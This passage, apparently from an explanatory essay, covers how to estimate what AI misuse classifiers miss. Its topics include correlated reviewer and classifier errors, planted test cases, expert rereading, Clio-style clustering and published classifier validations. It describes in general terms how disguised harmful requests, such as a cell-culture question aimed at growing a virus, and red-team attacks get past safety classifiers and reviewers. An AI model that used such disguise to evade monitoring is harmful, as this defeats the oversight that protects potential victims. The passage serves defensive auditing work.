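The observed share is the proportion of items on which both raters are right or both are wrong, and the expected share is what that proportion would be if their errors were independent. Among the 1,000 harmful conversations in the invented audit, both raters are right on 760 and both are wrong on 160, so the observed share is 92%. Each rater is right 80% of the time, so the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Error consistency is therefore (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. In the version of the audit with independent errors, it is zero.

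The auditor should calculate error consistency separately for harmful and harmless items. Over the whole million conversations, it would be 0.20 even in the version with independent errors, because almost all the mistakes fall on the few harmful conversations. Kim and colleagues mention that the measure also doesn't account for whether two raters who are both wrong gave the same wrong answer. This matters when reviewers choose between categories of harm, but not when the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless".

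Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, checked independence in a similar way. To estimate how many web pages contain AI-written text, they used two detectors and a model that assumes the detectors' errors are independent. To test that assumption for false alarms, they used 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, when there was so little AI-written text online that they could treat every flag as a mistake. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, very close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

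It held less well for misses. The detectors' misses had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two collections of text known to involve AI. Visokay and colleagues note that their model therefore overstates how strongly a pass from both detectors indicates human writing, and so tends to underestimate the amount of AI text. An auditor who had tested only harmless material would have found no dependence.

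They left a third detector out of the model because it came from the same developer as one of the others and made similar mistakes. On one collection, the third detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the related detector had missed, but only 4% of those it had found. The odds ratio was about 13, well above 1 but far below the 76 in the invented audit. These were all automated detectors, so the figures don't measure how strongly a human reviewer's errors depend on a classifier's.

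Misuse auditors have no equivalent of the web before 2022, and conversations known to be harmful are harder to obtain than AI-written essays. A correlation measured on test items also applies only to similar material. If the auditor builds the test set from conversations that a classifier or a reviewer once caught, it will leave out the ones that neither caught.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who can't measure the dependence between the reviewers' errors and the classifier's can still show how much it affects the result. The reviewers in the invented audit found 40 conversations that the classifier had missed. The auditor can divide 40 by several plausible values of the reviewers' recall on such conversations to get a range of estimates for the classifier's total misses.

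| Reviewers' recall on the classifier's misses | Total misses | Shared misses | Classifier's true recall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 94% | 5 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 91% | 19 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 76 |
| 10% | 400 | 360 | 67% | 171 |

The same 40 discoveries are consistent with 50 to 400 real misses. Even the top row assumes some dependence, because if errors were fully independent, the reviewers would recognise 95% of the classifier's misses and the total would be 42.

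This range differs from a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty from reading only a sample and narrows as the sample grows. The range in the table remains even though the reviewers in the invented audit read every conversation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for audits of language models' answers. A real audit of a sample has both kinds of uncertainty, so each row would need its own confidence interval.

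Auditors should choose rows based on evidence where there is any. The third detector in Visokay and colleagues' study recognised 64% of the texts that the related detector had missed. In the mammography study, specialists who worked without the software's marks found roughly 55% of the cancers that the software had not marked. At those rates, 40 discoveries would mean about 63 or 73 misses. But neither study involved misuse, where people may deliberately disguise harmful requests. An auditor would need a specific reason to leave out the lower rows, such as reviewers' results on planted cases that the classifier is known to miss.

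## Audits designed to keep the errors apart

The estimates in the last table ranged from 50 to 400 misses because the auditor did not know what share of the classifier's misses the reviewers would recognise. A company can redesign its audit to measure that share, or to raise it by removing reasons for reviewers and the classifier to make the same mistakes. These designs require anything from almost no extra work to months of expert reading, and each leaves some shared misses.

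### Labelling before the model's answer appears

The easiest change is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Gao and colleagues did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, where one trained annotator per language labelled short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The annotator saw a model's output only after making a first judgment. A senior expert then audited a random selection of the labels and some of the cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. If the evidence was unclear, the annotator's label stood.

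This order protects the first label from the model's suggestion, but the models still influenced the work in two other ways. A model had disagreed with an older human label on about two thirds of the texts, so a model helped choose what the annotators read. The same written rules also served as the annotators' guidelines and the models' instructions. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage because one edit updates both, but in a misuse audit, an omission in the rules would mislead the annotators and the models alike.

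Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. They had 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 findings each showed. Eleven saw an AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise.

| | AI's verdict shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
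| Findings the AI flagged that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Findings the AI did not flag that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The third row matters most for an audit of misses because it covers the findings the AI passed. The difference in that row was in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The effect on flagged findings was clearer and came almost entirely from findings on which radiologists tend to disagree. In the breast-screening study, by contrast, marks made a large difference to the detection of cancers the software had left unmarked, though that study compared marks with no marks.

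Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdict took no measurable extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who answered first later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, so the AI's verdict had little influence by then. An auditor should still count the first answer, since it is the only one the model can't have affected.

Reviewers who never see the model's answer can still make the same mistakes as the model. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to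 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The tie-breakers' results show how much the errors still overlapped. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a case that one person got right is, if anything, easier for the next. None of these people had seen the AI's answer, so the shared errors must come from the cases themselves.

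### Planting known misses in the queue

A disguised request is no easier to recognise when the model's answer is hidden, but an auditor can measure how often reviewers recognise one. The auditor takes conversations that are known to be harmful and that the classifier passed, and mixes them into the ordinary review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. The share of these planted cases that reviewers mark as harmful estimates their recall on the classifier's misses.

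Suppose the reviewers in the invented audit with shared errors find 10 of 50 planted cases. Their recall on such cases is then 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Dividing the 40 misses they found in real traffic by these recall values gives the following estimates.

| Reviewers' recall on planted cases | Classifier's total misses | Classifier's true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 364 | 69% |
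| 20% | 200 | 80% |
| 33% | 121 | 87% |

The uncorrected figure of 95% lies well outside this range. If the audit had planted 200 cases and reviewers had found 40 of them, the range would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

Planted cases also help when an audit finds nothing. Reviewers who found no misses among 50,000 unflagged conversations could rule out more than about 60 misses that they would recognise in the whole traffic. But if their recall on planted cases might be as low as 11%, there could be up to about 545 misses in total, and the classifier's recall could be as low as 59%.

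The correction works only with cases that the classifier missed, because reviewers recognise far more of the ones it flagged. The cases also have to go into the ordinary queue. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a separate test in which half the conversations are harmful would probably make reviewers look more accurate than they are in their normal work.

#### Planted weapons at airports

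Airports have used planted cases for years. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In the European Union, many airports take screeners with low scores off the job until they have retrained and passed a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images.

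Undercover tests have produced very different results. Fortune (2015) reported that government testers posing as passengers got weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The two figures come from different countries and measure different things. For instance, the testers could hide items on their bodies and were trying to get past the whole checkpoint. But people who misuse a chatbot are also trying to get past its safeguards, so a high score on routine planted cases is weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch them.

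Some planted images are also easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the ratings indicated a visual flaw or an implausible scenario in 34%. One common scenario showed a gun on top of a small purse, an implausible place for a terrorist to put it. The share was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding guns. Test conversations written by staff may have similar giveaways, such as unusually tidy wording or an account with no history. Real conversations that the classifier missed lack most of these.

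*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how managing such tests can distort their results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, might replace a planted image that nearly everyone caught with a harder one. If screeners often missed an image, the agency might reconsider whether it was unrealistically difficult. Both steps make sense for training, but they make the score depend partly on which images the managers keep. An auditor who drops planted conversations because they seem impossible to catch will remove the evidence of misses shared by reviewers and classifiers.

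The agency also had trouble keeping its undercover tests secret. Local staff at each airport recruited people to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. When an outside contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests, and a smaller airport reported difficulty finding testers its screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between local and contractor results shrank after the agency discussed the contractor's findings with local managers. A company with a small review team faces the same problem, since reviewers talk and may remember earlier cases. It could have an outside party choose the cases and use each one only once.

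Planting also needs maintenance. Software problems on new X-ray machines disabled it at some American airports for long periods, and nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013. GAO notes that the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

#### Misses that nobody has found

The most serious objection to planted cases is that someone had to discover them, so they may leave out the kinds of misuse that reviewers never recognise. Suppose the classifier's 200 misses include 100 that reviewers recognise 40% of the time and 100 they never recognise. The reviewers still find 40 misses in real traffic. But if all the planted cases come from the first group, the reviewers will find about 40% of them, and the auditor will estimate 40/0.4 = 100 misses. The estimated recall is 89%, which is closer to the true 80% than the original estimate of 95% but still too high.

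The estimate of misses can also be too high, because specialists who try to break a company's safeguards may write requests that are better disguised than most real misuse. If reviewers find only 5% of those requests, the estimate rises to 800 misses and estimated recall falls to 50%. An auditor can limit both errors by drawing planted cases from several sources and reporting results for each source separately.

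A company that trains its reviewers on planted cases needs new planted cases to test them, because such training mostly helps people detect targets like the ones they were shown.

### Reviewers with other knowledge and other questions

A microbiologist would probably recognise that the question about trouble with a cell culture was really about growing a virus. Suppose experts read all the conversations in the invented audit and recognise 780 of the 800 misuse conversations that the classifier flagged and 140 of the 200 that it missed. The classifier's measured recall is then 780/920, or 85%, compared with 95% against the ordinary reviewers' labels.

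There are too few experts to read every conversation, but software can select conversations for them by subject instead of by apparent harm. It could select the disguised question, which has a classifier score of only 0.04 but still mentions cell cultures. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged conversations concern laboratory biology, and 20 of the classifier's 200 misses are among them. At a minute each, a biologist could read all 5,000 in about two weeks. A random sample would need about 100,000 conversations to include 20 misses of any kind.

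The evidence for using experts is indirect. When the second person in Berger and colleagues' simulation came from the most accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points for the least accurate first judges and by 5.6 points for the most accurate. When the second person came from the least accurate third, the procedure did slightly worse than AI advice. This supports assigning disputed cases to the most accurate people, but it doesn't show that their errors are less similar to the AI's.

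Experts can also be swayed by a model's answer, so they too should label before seeing it. Schroeder and colleagues left open whether specialists would resist suggestions better than their crowdworkers did. Fogliato and colleagues studied veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Seeing the AI's verdict first still affected them, though hardly at all on findings that were critical to the animal's health.

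Native speakers can catch idiom and tone that machine translation loses, but they may also apply different standards. When Gao and colleagues relabelled texts under more detailed rules, the new labels for the speaker's gender agreed almost perfectly with the old ones in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9), but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). Annotators had differed over whether details such as a mention of a husband or wife count as evidence of gender. If a native speaker and a classifier disagree about a threat, the auditor therefore has to find out whether the classifier misunderstood the language or the speaker applied a different rule.

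Knowing the language isn't enough either. The original annotators in Gao and colleagues' project were native or proficient speakers working through large batches. Judged against the revised labels, they rarely marked an attribute that was absent, but for most attributes they often caught only about half the cases. The comparison used texts chosen largely because a model's output differed from the annotators' label, so they probably caught a larger share in ordinary texts.

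None of these people will report a harm that the rules omit if the form covers only the rules. To find those harms, a company can ask some reviewers an open question such as "Could this conversation help someone hurt another person, and if so, how?" before they see the taxonomy. The reviewer who disliked the messages meant to isolate a man's girlfriend could then say so in the answer.

People who answer open questions often disagree, as they did when giving personal views in the hate-speech experiment, so their answers are more useful as leads to investigate than as labels. Someone has to group the answers, decide which ones describe real harm, and count those separately from policy violations. A company could do this for a few thousand conversations a year and update its taxonomy with the results. But an open question won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand what the virus question is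 for.

### Other routes to the same harm

All these designs require someone to recognise the harm by reading a single conversation, but some harm is discovered in other ways. A fraud victim may go to the police, who find a script the chatbot wrote on the suspect's laptop. The company can then look up the original conversation and check whether the classifier flagged it. Nobody had to notice anything suspicious in the text, so a well-disguised request is as likely to be found as an obvious one, provided it led to the same harm.

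Suppose investigations lead to 30 harmful conversations, 18 of which the classifier had flagged. The estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. This estimate would be too low if the company blocks flagged requests, because blocked requests rarely lead to an incident. It is more reliable if the classifier only records its flags. In either case, the 12 missed conversations make good planted cases, since neither the classifier nor a reviewer discovered them.

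User reports work similarly but depend on someone having a reason to complain. People who misuse a chatbot won't report themselves, and their victims may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Moderators who rely on reports can miss most of the harm even where victims can see it, as on Bluesky.

A company can also look for weak spots by comparing groups of similar conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A Claude model summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by similarity, and a model then titles each group. To check the company's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had another Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

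The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Groups with a high score but few flags were ones where the classifiers may have missed misuse. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's rules prohibited them. They flagged 60% of a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play. The system also revealed networks of accounts producing spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules.

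It was also cheap. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the million in the invented audit would cost about $490.

But the method brings back some of the dependence it could help remove. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as the truth when they judged the classifiers. If the classifier is also a version of Claude, as some of Anthropic's are, both may miss the same disguised request, and its group will have a low score and few flags. The translations show that the two models' errors did not overlap completely in 2024, but they don't show how much overlap remained, because the method could not detect a miss that both models shared. Anthropic's 2026 scan of contractor exchanges had the same weakness. Scoring with another developer's model would help somewhat, although models from different companies also share many errors. It would be a more independent check to have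 people read a few conversations from every group, including those that look harmless.

Rare misuse is also hard to find this way, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a group contains 500 questions about cell cultures and one is the disguised virus request. If the model gives that request a 5 and all the others a 1, the group's average rises only from 1 to 1.008. The method suits common misuse that a classifier handles badly, but it will usually miss a rare request for help with a weapon.

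### Rereading what both sides passed

The most direct way to find shared misses is to reread conversations that both the classifier and the reviewers passed. In the invented audit with shared errors, 160 of the 999,160 such conversations are shared misses, or about one in 6,200. An expert who recognises every miss would find about eight in a random sample of 50,000. At a minute per conversation, reading the sample would take 833 hours, roughly half a working year.

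The result would still be imprecise. Eight misses in a sample of that size would be consistent with 69 to 315 misses in total, which puts the classifier's recall between 69% and 88%. The 50 planted cases gave almost the same range, 69% to 87%, and took less than an hour of reviewers' time. But planted cases are useful only if they resemble the misses nobody has found, and a random sample doesn't need that assumption. A company could use planted cases routinely and review a large random sample once a year or after a major change to the classifier.

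The choice of second reader matters at least as much as the number of conversations reread. If the second reader has the same training as the first and recognises only a fifth of the shared misses, rereading 50,000 conversations will find one or two of them. The second reader should also label each conversation without seeing the first label, because Yang and colleagues proved that repeated checks of an existing label can be uninformative. In their model, the final arbiter can also share the bias, so seniority alone does not protect against it.

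A company can reduce the cost by concentrating on the areas where reviewers miss the most planted cases. If they miss most planted biology cases but few fraud cases, experts can reread the biology conversations first. In about a third of the texts that Gao and colleagues' annotators relabelled, the model and the old label had agreed. Including even a modest share of such cases gives an audit some chance of finding shared errors. The auditor should record how likely each conversation was to be reread, in order to weight the results correctly.

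### What published validations disclose

Recent validations use some of these designs, but their headline figures rarely come from real traffic. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of concerning queries in a preliminary test, with no false alarms. It developed the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose experts know things about nuclear weapons that an AI company's reviewers don't. Such knowledge can expose misuse that both the reviewers and the classifier miss.

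The rules and the test items were less independent. The NNSA had spent a year testing Anthropic's models and drawn up a list of warning signs. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used material based on this list both to train the classifier and to test it. The test prompts were synthetic because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. A warning sign missing from the list could therefore be missing from both the training and the test.

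FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the agency helped refine the classifier by confirming whether its labels on more than 300 prompts were correct. That suggests the experts saw the classifier's answer before giving their own, at least at that stage. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were accurate. With no false alarms, this implies that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, and that the classifier missed roughly 11 of those 220. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on prompts like these is about 91% to 97%.

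*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier released for anyone to run, takes the use of common rules further. A detailed written constitution determines which harmful and harmless examples should exist, and software samples from the resulting collection and divides it into training, evaluation and test sets. Developers can easily trace a failure to a particular rule and generate more examples of that failure, but a harm that the constitution omits would appear in none of the three sets.

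Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers with people who were trying to defeat them. They reported how many serious weaknesses these testers found per thousand queries and how many hours each weakness took to find. The testers wrote their own attacks, so the test items didn't come from the training data. However, the query count included only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, so the classifier's own decisions affected the rate per thousand queries.

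Cunningham and colleagues report the share of queries in real traffic that each system refused in its first week. Anthropic writes of the nuclear classifier that "early deployment data suggests the classifier works well with real Claude conversations". Neither statement estimates how much the classifiers missed.

Where rechecking does happen, it is also incomplete. In the AI Security Leaderboard evaluation, for example, reviewers relabelled only the responses on which the evaluator and the first labeller disagreed.

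A company could make its miss rate much easier to interpret by reporting a few facts alongside it:

- what the reviewers could see when they gave the label that counted, including any score, flag or earlier verdict
- who wrote the definition of harm, and whether the developers also used it to train the classifier
- who chose the items, and how likely each kind of conversation was to be included
- how many conversations that both the classifier and the reviewers had passed were read again, by whom, and how many turned out to be harmful
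- how many planted cases the reviewers found, out of how many, and where those cases came from
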